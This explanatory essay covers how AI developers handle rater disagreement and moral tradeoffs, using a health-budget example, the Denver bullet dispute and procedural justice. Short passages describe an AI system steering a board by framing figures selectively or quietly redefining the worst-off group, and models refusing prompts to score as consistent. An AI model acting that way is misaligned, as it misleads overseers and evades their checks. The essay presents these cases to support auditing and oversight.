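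Suppose 60 of 100 raters count all life-years equally and so rank the packages A, B, C. The other 40 give three times the weight to a life-year for the worst off, and so rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have come first. Nobody should fund package C, since B dominates it, yet including it changes the result. The 60 raters who prefer A could also put it first by lying. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would lead with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have this incentive to lie whenever a developer pools their answers.

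The method also ignores how much each option matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have rich parents and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. If reading about the grants takes 1 point of benefit from each of 80 rich students and gives 10 points to each of 20 poorer students, the information does 200 points of good and 80 of harm, but 80% of users vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such choices alone. They also warn that giving extra influence to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

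Their alternative is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range, and judged each answer by the low end of that range, did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers (66% against 68%).

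Zhang, Wang and colleagues extended the idea by using raters' statements of how strongly they preferred an answer. They measured how often a model rated a pair of answers that raters disagreed on as more divisive than a pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, while the best new model on each dataset did modestly better than guessing, scoring 0.62 and 0.65. No method could separate the two groups in the 60–40 example from a single anonymous choice between A and B per rater, because the data would be identical. A method would also need statements of how strong the preferences were, comparisons with other options, or repeated answers from the same people.

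### Datasets that keep the disagreement

To study who disagrees, researchers need each rater's answers, not just the average. DICES (2023), an early dataset of this kind from Google, recorded raters' backgrounds alongside their judgments of whether chatbot conversations were safe. PRISM (2024) recruited participants in 75 countries, who often discussed controversial topics such as religion and politics, according to *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025).

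The two collections that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied are larger. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Their creators at first published only combined ratings, and the public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs on which raters disagreed most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual ratings and examined samples of the divided pairs by hand. A pair could have several causes of disagreement.

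| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| How to refuse a request | 20% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements are genuine differences in preference, but few are about how to weigh one moral good against another. A health authority could learn little from the data about how people value life-years. A reward model trained on the data may score the case for option A higher because it is shorter.

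### How many raters a system is worth

If raters disagree, a system can't match all of them, and a score of 80% agreement may be better than it sounds. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, propose a more informative measure, *rater equivalence*. It works as follows:

1. Several people judge each item independently.
2. The researcher sets one person's judgments aside and scores the system by how well it predicts them.
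3. The researcher combines the judgments of one, two, three or more of the others and scores each panel in the same way.
4. The system's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that does as well as the system.

A system for detecting personal attacks on Wikipedia performed as well as 7.63 raters after the researchers adjusted its probabilities. A system for judging whether news was credible performed as well as 0.48 raters, so it did no better than asking one person about 48% of the items and guessing the rest from the overall average. Reddit votes predicted which of two images people would prefer about as well as 2.39 raters, although most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

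Resnick and colleagues advise against scoring a system by the majority's answer when the question has no right answer beyond people's own judgments. If 60% of people prefer A, a system that always recommends A agrees with 60% of them. But it would score 65% against the majority vote of three raters, and its score would approach 100% as the panel grew, hiding the 40% who disagree.

Resnick and colleagues give a stronger warning about questions that have a right answer nobody has access to. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time. A perfect system would agree with them on 90% of items. So would a system that was right only 80% of the time, if it repeated all the raters' mistakes and made as many of its own. The paper shows that when all mistakes are equally harmful, no panel size guarantees the correct score, or even the correct ranking of two systems. Resnick and colleagues consider such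 questions uncommon because most facts come to light eventually. But if moral realists are right, the choice between A and B is one of them. A system that scored as well as seven reviewers would then be good at predicting reviewers' answers, but those answers could often be wrong.

### Who gets the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models, all now old, with people from earlier studies of kidney allocation.

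In one experiment, people and models chose between two patients in 14 scenarios that varied the patients' ages, drinking habits and number of dependents. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority view, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. In another, 289 people compared eight kinds of patient, each young or old, a light or heavy drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People and models agreed on which two kinds should come first and which two should come last. Among the other four, people gave most weight to age, while many models gave most to drinking. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes let heavy drinking and poor health outweigh youth.

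The researchers also gave participants the option to flip a coin. People chose it fairly often, but the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

These results show that an overseer can't judge how contested a choice is from how firmly a model makes it. They don't establish that the models chose badly. If 60% of people would choose patient A, a model that always chooses A agrees with a random person 60% of the time, while a model that copied the split by choosing A in 60% of cases would agree only 52% of the time. People's indecision isn't always wise, either. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State news article, quotes Hosseini as suggesting that people may flip a coin to avoid responsibility. The people in the studies also had no specified medical training.

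Training helped only partly. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. When the models could flip a coin instead of choosing, the trained models did so more often, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

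### Contradictions in the rules

Developers also train models on a *model specification*, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Like instructions to raters, a specification can be ambiguous. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for weak points in these specifications. They drew pairs of values at random from a list of more than 3,000 and had AI models write requests that set the two against each other. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 300,000 requests.

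Twelve models answered each request, and an AI judge scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Three AI judges then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five failed this check on 9.7% of the requests that divided the models most, compared with 0.7% of those that divided them least.

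Some of these failures came from conflicting rules. Under one rule, models should assume that users mean well, while others restrict dangerous information. If a request could come from either a researcher or a criminal, answering may break one rule and refusing may break the other. Other failures came from ambiguous wording. For example, when two models answered a question about charging poorer regions lower prices, one stressed fairness and the other the market, and it was unclear how to apply the rule requiring an "objective point of view".

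The failure rates are rough because any two judges gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers. But the method saves overseers a lot of work, because a reviewer who is shown two conflicting rules can confirm the conflict without having to search for it or know how to resolve it. A health authority could test its own funding rules the same way before giving them to an AI system.

### What to do with a divided public

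Developers can respond to lasting disagreement in several ways.

| Response | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | The minority loses every time, however much it has at stake | The authority can fund only one package, and a vote counts everyone equally |
| Choose a jury of raters | Whoever picks the jury can pick the result | The choice is open to view, and critics can try another jury |
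| Give several answers | The authority still has to choose | It learns which options have a reasonable case |
| Let users steer the model | Users may steer it towards harming others | Screening can still rule out options such as D |
| Abstain | The money has to be spent | The system can still report the facts and what the choice depends on |

The jury option comes from "jury learning", which Resnick and colleagues describe. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would answer, and the user then specifies the makeup of a simulated jury. Suppose 30% of city residents and 80% of rural residents would choose A. A jury drawn equally from both would favour A by 55% to 45%, but one with three city residents for every rural one would favour B by 57.5% to 42.5%. Jury learning requires the user to choose this mix explicitly, while in ordinary training it depends on who happened to be hired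 as raters.

Steering a model works only if it can apply the values it receives. Dickerson and colleagues found that models could not recover a person's preferences from a few of that person's past choices. A health authority would do better to state as a number how much weight it gives the worst off, so that anyone can check the recommendation against it.

A model can easily look consistent by abstaining, though abstaining can also be an honest response to a hard choice. Gupta and colleagues tested models on about 115,000 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for arguments on opposite sides of a public controversy. Models earned points for taking the same position both times, and a model that refused every prompt would score 100 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest score among chat models, 69, but it refused 30% of the prompts. GPT-4o scored 25 and refused almost none.

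Other tests penalise models for not answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the most divisive prompts in one benchmark and found six unclear requests for which at least one model had asked what the user meant. The AI judge marked that reply down in five of the six cases. Training on such verdicts would teach models to answer unclear requests when they should ask for clarification.

### Who the raters are

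All these methods depend on whose answers the developer collects. Resnick and colleagues cite research in which algorithms did well by the standards of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but worse by the standards of other groups. Harvey and colleagues report that companies often outsource rating to low-paid workers in poorer countries. Managers may treat disagreement as a sign of poor work and refuse to pay, even when unclear instructions caused the disagreement. Raters who expect this have a reason to give the answer they think others will give, so a dataset can show more agreement than exists.

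A more representative sample would correct some of these faults, but it would not give the raters any authority. The people in the kidney studies answered questions about imaginary patients, and nobody asked them to set policy for real ones. Commercial raters apply instructions that a company wrote, usually without knowing which decisions their answers will affect. If an AI system recommends A because 60% of its raters favoured that kind of answer, a patient who loses treatment as a result can reasonably ask who gave those raters a say.

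## Cases in which factual premises were separated from value weights

A health board can check much of a recommendation before it agrees on how much weight to give the worst off. Experts estimate the effects of each option, the board decides how much each effect matters, and a formula combines the estimates with the board's weights. The best-known use of this method concerned police bullets in Denver.

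### The Denver bullet dispute

In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to change its handgun ammunition. It argued that the usual round-nosed bullet had too little "stopping effectiveness", so someone who had been shot might still fire back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, claiming that it would flatten on impact, stop people more reliably, penetrate less and be less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), minority groups and others replied that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused far worse injuries. A draft law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned it. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

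The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman intervened, and described the case in *Science* in 1976. They thought the two sides were arguing for and against particular bullets without separating what a bullet ought to achieve from what each bullet does. Officials had ended up making amateur judgments about ballistics, while ballistics experts made amateur judgments about policy. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), explains how Hammond and Adelman divided the work:

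1. Policymakers identified what mattered to them. They named stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each of these measures.
3. The policymakers could not agree on how much each measure should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested counting all three equally.
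4. Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings with the weights to find the best bullet.

The usual way to combine them is an additive formula, which Hammond, Klitz and Cook (1977), in *How Systems Analysts Can Provide More Effective Assistance to the Policy Maker*, write as:

J = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here J is an option's overall score, each x is the option's rating on one measure, and each w is a *value weight*, which sets how much that measure counts relative to the others. Measures of harm, such as danger to bystanders, enter with a minus sign.

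The ratings showed that a bullet could stop people more effectively without being more dangerous, because stopping effectiveness depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and harm to bystanders depended mostly on how far the bullet penetrated. Hammond and Adelman found a bullet that was better than the city's existing one on all three measures. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the department had recommended. The City Council and the other parties accepted it, and the police began to use it.

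### How much the weights contributed

The new bullet dominated the old one, so anyone who cared only about the three measures had reason to switch, whatever weights they preferred. The weights mattered only for choosing among the undominated bullets. According to Dawes, there were just eight, and any weighting would have picked one of them. The city therefore never had to decide how much extra injury would be acceptable in return for protecting police officers. A health board choosing between A and B has no option that is better in every respect, so it can't expect to reach agreement as easily.

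Equal weights weren't neutral, either. The experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting both gave harm about two-thirds of the total weight and stopping effectiveness one-third. Someone who saw the two kinds of harm as a single concern would have given harm and stopping effectiveness half each.

The comparison also depended on which bullet was used as the baseline. Paust (1975), in *Letter from Paust to Town RE*, told the ACLU of Colorado that a proposed new Denver bullet would transfer about 3.6 times as much energy to the body as a normal .38 Special, the standard round in most American police departments. He thought the city's "old" bullet could also transfer far more energy than the normal round. His letter doesn't mention Hammond and Adelman's study, and the bullet he criticized may not be the one they recommended. But the study's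 bullet could have been less harmful than Denver's old one and still more harmful than the bullets most other cities used.

### The health budget as a formula

The authority can write the value of each package as its total life-years plus k times the life-years that go to the worst off:

Value of A = 1,000 + 100k

Value of B = 800 + 400k

A life-year for the worst off counts once in the total plus k for the extra weight, so it counts the same as anyone else's when k is 0 and twice as much when k is 1. B is preferred when 300k is greater than 200, so the *switching weight*, the value weight at which the preferred option changes, is k = 2/3. This matches the 1.67 threshold in the budget debate, since 1 + 2/3 is about 1.67.

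Suppose an auditor finds that the AI system counted 100 patients' life-years twice, all of them outside the worst-off group, and cuts A's total from 1,000 to 900. B then wins when 300k is greater than 100, so the switching weight falls to 1/3.

| k | A before the audit | A after the audit | B | Better before | Better after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | A | A |
| 1/3 | 1,033 | 933 | 933 | A | Tie |
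| 1/2 | 1,050 | 950 | 1,000 | A | B |
| 2/3 | 1,067 | 967 | 1,067 | Tie | B |
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,200 | B | B |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,600 | B | B |

The auditor could find the mistake without having an opinion about fairness, and a board member can choose k without knowing about drug trials. A patient who disagrees with the board's k can try another value and see whether the decision changes. Each of these checks takes less effort than reconsidering the whole budget. Choosing k is still a moral judgment, but the board only has to decide whether it is above or below 2/3.

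The audit changes the choice only for people whose k lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Someone with a k of 2 would prefer B by 400 points before the audit, so A's total would have to be 400 life-years too low to change that person's choice. A reviewer can use such margins to decide which facts to check.

If the board's members set k at 0.8, 1 and 2, they all prefer B and can approve it without settling their disagreement about how much the worst off matter. If they set k at 0, 0.5 and 2, they are divided, and the second member switches to B because of the audit, which gives B a majority.

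Past decisions provide another check. If the authority gave up 300 life-years in total last year to secure 200 more for the worst off, its k must have been at least 1.5. Choosing A this year implies that k is at most 2/3. The authority may have a good reason for the difference, and a reviewer can ask for that reason without deciding which year's weight was better.

### Other attempts to separate facts from values

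In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a points system to divide cuts to graduate fellowships, based on defined indices, each department's merit and needs. The committee told him, "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later, it adopted such a system after concluding that it could not make the cuts by intuition, politically or ethically. Departments could then see the basis for their cuts, although this doesn't show that the cuts were fair.

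Experts may be less cooperative when they distrust each other. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes a dispute about very high-voltage power lines in New York State. Marino and Becker thought the lines' electromagnetic fields might be dangerous, and four other experts had argued that they weren't. Mazur acted as a referee and tried to get the two sides to agree on a list of the factual claims they disputed.

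Marino and Becker's first list included the claim that no likely biological effect of the fields could be shown to be harmless. Nobody could refute this, because no study can rule out every possible hazard. After the other side objected, Marino and Becker made their claims more specific, predicting that people exposed to a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, behaviour, and heart and nervous system function. Two of the four opposing experts found this specific enough to deny. A third thought it was still almost impossible to test but suggested improvements, and the fourth did not comment. The exchange also showed that one expert had never held a view that Marino and Becker attributed to him.

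The experts who defended the lines then refused to debate the list, partly because they feared a public debate would give their critics credibility. Mazur and colleagues conclude that many technical disputes are mainly about political goals, but they still think an impartial report on the facts is worthwhile for people who have not taken a side.

Even a cooperative process can leave experts in control of the values. Stewart, Dennis and Ely (1984), in *Citizen Participation and Judgment in Policy Analysis*, studied urban air-quality planning with a citizen task force. The planners' judgments, rather than the citizens', seemed to determine the outcome. An authority can make this easier to detect by recording who supplied each weight and estimate.

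### Does it matter exactly which weights one picks?

Dawes gives evidence that rough weights are often good enough. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students correlated only 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave them. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's college correlated 0.48 with the faculty ratings. The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students. In another study, expert doctors described biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. Their severity ratings didn't predict survival time, but a formula combining the details they had recorded did.

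Dawes explains such results by saying that people are better at picking out relevant information than at combining it, which is a good reason to have a formula do the combining. However, the predictions in these studies could be checked against outcomes such as later grades or survival times, and there is no such outcome for checking the board's choice of k.

There is also a mathematical reason why rough weights may not be good enough for moral tradeoffs. Suppose one person scores options by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are measures on standardised scales. If the correlation between X and Y is r, the correlation between the two people's scores is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). When X and Y are uncorrelated, this is 0.80, so the two people will mostly favour the same options. Dawes warns that such agreement holds generally only when the measures aren't negatively correlated.

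| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two people's scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.36 |

Once a reviewer has removed the dominated options, an option that does better on one of two measures must do worse on the other, so changing the weights can reverse the ranking. Rough weights are therefore least reliable for choosing among the options that remain.

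### Value judgments within the factual estimates

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't leave all value judgments to others. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People reasonably demand more evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. Philosophers call the possibility of such mistakes *inductive risk*.

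In the budget case, a trial might suggest that B would also save 60 life-years among patients outside the worst-off group, with a p-value of 0.06. By convention, researchers often call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05. An analyst who follows this convention leaves out the 60 life-years, and the switching weight stays at 0.67. Including them raises B's total to 860 and lowers the switching weight to 140/300, or about 0.47. For a board member with a k of 0.5, which option is better depends on whether the analyst follows the convention.

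The philosopher Heather Douglas rejects the ideal of value-free science. She notes that its defenders already accepted that moral and social values should influence which projects scientists choose and how they treat human subjects. Arguments from inductive risk go further by giving values a role in assessing evidence. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among philosophers who study the subject that the value-free ideal is untenable, though some still defend it. *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* argues that experts can replace the value-free ideal with another that still protects the integrity of their reasoning.

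Decision analysts can reply that experts should report probabilities and let the board decide what to do with them. If the extra 60 life-years have a 50% chance of being real, the analyst can add 30 to B's total, which gives a switching weight of about 0.57. Rudner anticipated this reply and pointed out that the expert still has to decide whether the evidence for the 50% is good enough.

Mazur and colleagues argue, more practically, that it is enough to remove obvious value judgments from factual claims, without separating facts and values completely, because values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, do no harm. A reviewer can test whether a value judgment affects the decision by calculating the result with and without the 60 life-years. If every board member has a k above 0.67, B wins both times and the analyst's standard of evidence doesn't affect the decision.

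Experts may also judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes an experiment with 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. They read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. The researchers swapped the studies' methods for half the students. Students rated a study more highly if it supported their own view, whichever method it used. Another experiment found a similar bias in professionals on both sides of the debate about extrasensory perception.

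To limit this bias, the authority can have reviewers assess a trial's methods before they learn its results or which package it supports. It can also ask experts who favour A and experts who favour B to rate the same evidence separately. If the highest and lowest estimates lead to the same choice, the board can proceed without deciding which experts are biased.

### Weights that change with the question

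People may not have a fixed weight k for an analyst to discover, because their answers can depend on how the analyst words the question. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Hammond's research tradition usually infers weights instead of asking people to name an abstract number. The person judges a series of cases, and the analyst uses statistical regression to find the weights that best reproduce those judgments. The wording of the cases can still affect people's answers.

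The board can allow for this by asking each member the question in several ways and keeping the whole range of answers. A member whose answers imply values of k from 0.8 to 1.5 favours B throughout that range, but one whose answers imply values from 0.4 to 1.2 has no settled preference between A and B.

The range of options can also change what a weight means. Analysts often rescale each measure so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, then add the scores with equal weights. The table shows how A and B score when the analyst sets the scales using different lists of packages.

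| Packages on the list | Score of A | Score of B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| A, B and C | 1.00 | 1.20 | B |
| A, B and D | 1.05 | 1.00 | A |
| A, B, C and D | 1.08 | 1.17 | B |

C and D fail the earlier screening, so nobody should choose them, yet including them determines whether A or B comes first. Adding C makes A's lead over B in total life-years look smaller, because C has the lowest total. Adding D makes B's lead over A among the worst off look smaller, because D gives them nothing.

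The authority can avoid this problem by expressing k in life-years, since exchanging one life-year for another means the same thing whatever else is on the list. The bullet case is harder because stopping effectiveness and danger to bystanders are measured in different units. Analysts can then ask how much a change from a stated low level to a stated high level of one measure would matter, compared with a similar change in another. The answers apply only to those levels, so analysts have to ask again if the levels change.

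### What an additive formula leaves out

An additive formula assumes that each extra life-year for the worst off is worth the same, however many they already have. The board might instead want to guarantee them 200 life-years and give no extra weight beyond that. With a k of 1, the additive formula gives 1,100 for A and 1,200 for B. If the extra weight stops at 200 life-years, A still scores 1,100 but B scores 1,000. Using the additive formula, the board would choose B even though A is better by its own standards.

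Additive formulas can still be good approximations. Dawes cites an experiment in which people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that varied in size, shape and shade. The true values came from multiplying these features in pairs and adding the results, so the effect of each feature depended on the others. Yet scores made by adding the features correlated 0.97 with the true values, compared with an average of 0.84 for people's estimates. A formula that does well across many ellipses can still get a close choice wrong. Hammond and colleagues note that analysts can use other formulas, so the board could include its 200 life-year limit if someone thought to ask about it.

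Omitted options and measures are harder to detect because recalculating the scores won't reveal them. The Denver formula compared bullets, so it would not have helped the city decide whether to change the rules on when officers could fire. Its definition of stopping effectiveness also focused on a person who might shoot back, although police may shoot someone who turns out to be unarmed. A critic can often point out such an omission with much less effort than designing a complete analysis would take, but no check can guarantee that nothing is missing.

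Some objections concern rights that people refuse to trade for benefits. In the power-line dispute, farmers objected that utility companies could force them to sell sections of their land. A study showing that the electromagnetic fields were harmless would not have answered this objection. Paust called hollow-point bullets "illegal and cruel", and if he was right about the law, no gain in stopping effectiveness would have made them lawful. Decision analysts can apply such constraints before calculating scores, as the authority does when it excludes D.

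People may also refuse to name a k because they think the goods are incommensurable. Their choice may not show what they believe about k, even though choosing A implies a k of at most 2/3. Someone who can't rank A and B may still be unable to do so after A gains 10 life-years, which raises the switching weight only from 0.67 to 0.70. No single k fits this person, but a range from 0.5 to 1 does. An analyst who reports the range instead of its midpoint avoids implying a ranking that the person hasn't made.

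### Finding the weights in an AI system's advice

An authority can ask an AI system to set out its recommendation as the formula does, giving a source for every figure, each weight separately, and the switching weight. Reviewers can then check the life-year estimates against the trials, the patient numbers against medical records, and the costs against price lists. If there are too many figures, they can check a random sample. Reviewers cannot check a claim such as "A offers better value" until someone rewrites it to say what counts as value.

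A system can also build a weight into its descriptions. It could truthfully write that A produces 25% more life-years than B and has "some distributional drawbacks", without mentioning that B gives the worst off four times as many life-years. A reviewer could catch this by asking for the same figures about every option. A weight in the definition of a group is harder to notice. If the system defines the worst off more broadly, the group's life-years might rise from 100 to 250 under A and from 400 to 450 under B. The totals stay the same, but the switching weight rises from 2/3 to 1. A board member with a k of 0.8 would now choose A instead of B, perhaps without realising that the definition had changed.

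Reviewers can also infer the system's weight from its recommendations, as Hammond's followers do with people. They could keep the total life-years at 1,000 for A and 800 for B, keep A's figure for the worst off at 100, and vary B's figure for the worst off.

| Life-years for the worst off under B | Switching weight |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2.00 |
| 300 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.50 |
| 600 | 0.40 |

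If the system recommends A in the first three cases and B in the last two, it is using a weight k between 0.50 and 0.67. If the board had told it to use a k of 1, it should have recommended B in the third case too. The reviewer can identify this mistake without deciding whether 1 is the right weight. If the system instead recommends B at 300 and A at 500, no fixed k is consistent with its advice.

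The test budgets should look like real ones and be submitted to the system in the same way as real ones, because ChatGPT's advice in the lottery experiment differed between direct questions and conversations. Similarly, a system might apply the board's k when given a bare table but a different k when given a 300-page file from an official who clearly favours A.

A single real recommendation reveals much less about the system's weight, k. A system could recommend B this year with a k of either 0.7 or 7, but those two values would lead to opposite recommendations if next year's packages had a switching weight of 3.

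## Fair procedures as a reason to accept a decision

A board that knows the switching weight still has to decide whether k is above or below it, and its members may never agree. They may find it easier to agree on how to decide, such as by a majority vote after a public hearing. A patient who loses out could then have a reason to accept the result even if they think the board weighed the life-years badly. The decision would have *procedural legitimacy*, the standing a decision gets from how it was made, whether or not it was the best one.

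An overseer can easily check whether the board followed its procedure by reading the minutes, which show who attended, what they voted on and whether anyone published the reasons. This check doesn't require a view about the worst off. How much the overseer learns from it depends on how the procedure relates to the right answer.

### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

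| Kind | Is there a separate standard for the right result? | Does the procedure guarantee that result? | Rawls's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | One person cuts a cake and takes the last slice |
| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial |
| Pure | No | Any result is fair if people followed the procedure | A series of fair bets |

A person who cuts a cake and takes the last slice will make the slices equal to avoid being left with a small one. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. When people gamble, nobody can say in advance who ought to end up with the money, but any final split is fair if the odds were fair and nobody cheated.

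Rawls adds that the gamblers must actually place the bets. Almost any split of the money could have come from some series of fair bets, so that possibility alone does not justify a particular split. Similarly, if an AI system could accurately predict how a citizens' panel would vote on options A and B, its prediction would be good evidence of public opinion but would not have the authority of a vote.

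No known procedure guarantees the right answer to a moral tradeoff, so the choice between A and B is unlike the cake case. If moral realists are right that the choice has a correct answer, it is more like a trial. But new evidence sometimes exposes a wrongful conviction, and nothing similar would expose a wrong choice of k. If there is no correct answer, the choice is closer to the bets, though not exactly like them, because excluding disabled patients would be wrong even if the board had voted for it fairly.

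Rawls had a further category for such cases, quasi-pure procedural justice. Principles of justice rule out some laws and leave a range of others, and a law within that range is just if a properly constituted legislature enacts it. The budget case fits this pattern well, because screening removes C and D and a fair vote then decides between A and B.

### Accepting a decision without agreeing with it

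A fair vote gives A authority, but doesn't show that it is the best option. A board member who voted for B can therefore accept the decision while still believing that B was better. She will help carry out A, and will try to change it by arguing for B next year instead of obstructing this year's payments. If she changed her mind whenever she lost a vote, the board would lose an argument that it might need later.

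In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that fairness alone can't explain why votes have authority. Tossing a coin also treats everyone equally, yet few people would want to make laws that way. He concludes that a legitimate procedure must also tend to produce better decisions than chance, and that people with any reasonable point of view must be able to accept that it does. A decision can still be binding when it is wrong, like the mistaken verdict of an honest jury.

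Estlund doesn't infer that the wisest people should rule, because someone may know better than everyone else without having any right to give orders. He calls the assumption that knowing better gives someone that right the "expert/boss fallacy". Reasonable people would also disagree about who the wisest are, as the credentials problem suggests.

It is hard to tell whether a procedure tends to decide moral tradeoffs well when there are no known right answers to check against. Estlund argues that a procedure that is good at avoiding disasters everyone wants to avoid, such as famine and genocide, will probably do well on other questions too. People make the same assumption when they trust an adviser on hard cases because of good judgment on easy ones. An authority could test its procedure on invented budgets that include a package like D, but a good record of rejecting such packages wouldn't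 show how well the procedure chooses between A and B.

### Accountability for reasonableness

The best-known application of these ideas to health care began with American insurers. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked in a 1997 paper why a patient should accept an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment when people disagree about the principles of rationing. They proposed four conditions, which they called *accountability for reasonableness*:

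1. Publicity: the body publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
2. Relevant reasons: it relies only on reasons that people looking for fair terms of cooperation would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money.
3. Revision and appeal: patients and others can challenge a decision, and the body can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: a regulator, or some other arrangement, makes sure that the body meets the first three conditions.

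An overseer can check three of these mainly from records. Checking the second takes moral judgment, but less than choosing between the packages does, because the overseer only has to decide whether a reason should count at all. "A saves more life-years" and "B does more for the worst off" would count, but "the company that makes A's main drug employs many local voters" would not.

Since the main arguments for A and for B both pass, two authorities could meet all four conditions and make opposite choices. Daniels and Sabin accept this because they devised the conditions for cases where people can't agree on a principle to settle the matter. They expect published reasons to build up into something like case law, which makes it harder for an authority to treat similar patients differently without an explanation.

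### What happened when health bodies tried it

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service in England should fund. NICE explicitly adopted accountability for reasonableness in its guidance on social value judgments. It publishes draft recommendations, invites comments and lets companies and patient groups appeal. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to discuss questions such as whether a patient's age should matter.

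NICE has published value weights. In 2022 it began multiplying the health gains from treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much health patients would otherwise lose. If the authority in the budget case applied the higher figure to the worst off, k would be 0.7, and B would beat A by 1,080 to 1,070. With the lower figure, k would be 0.2, and A would win by 1,020 to 880. A patient who disagrees with either number can still see how it affects the result.

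Evaluations have found that NICE falls short of its own standard. Michael Schlander (2008) studied NICE's appraisal of drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and concluded that it was not yet a model of a deliberative process. In the same year the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had acted unfairly by giving a drug company a read-only copy of an economic model, so the company could not rerun it with different assumptions. Victoria Charlton, in *NICE and Fair?* (2020), traced changes in NICE's methods from 1999 to 2018. She found that its decision-making had become less public and that it had adopted some justifications it could not easily show to be relevant.

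Stephen Maluka and colleagues (2011) evaluated an attempt to use the four conditions in one Tanzanian district's health planning. The attempt improved transparency and involved more people, but late and unreliable funding, low public awareness and limited local autonomy held it back.

These evaluations judge how well a body met the conditions, but not whether meeting them led to better tradeoffs.

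### Do people accept decisions they consider fair?

In 1984, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the law and their dealings with police and courts, and he interviewed 804 of them again a year later. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) reports that people who thought the authorities had treated them fairly saw those authorities as more legitimate, even if the outcome had gone against them. The most important factors were a chance to speak, an official who seemed neutral and well-meaning, and respectful treatment.

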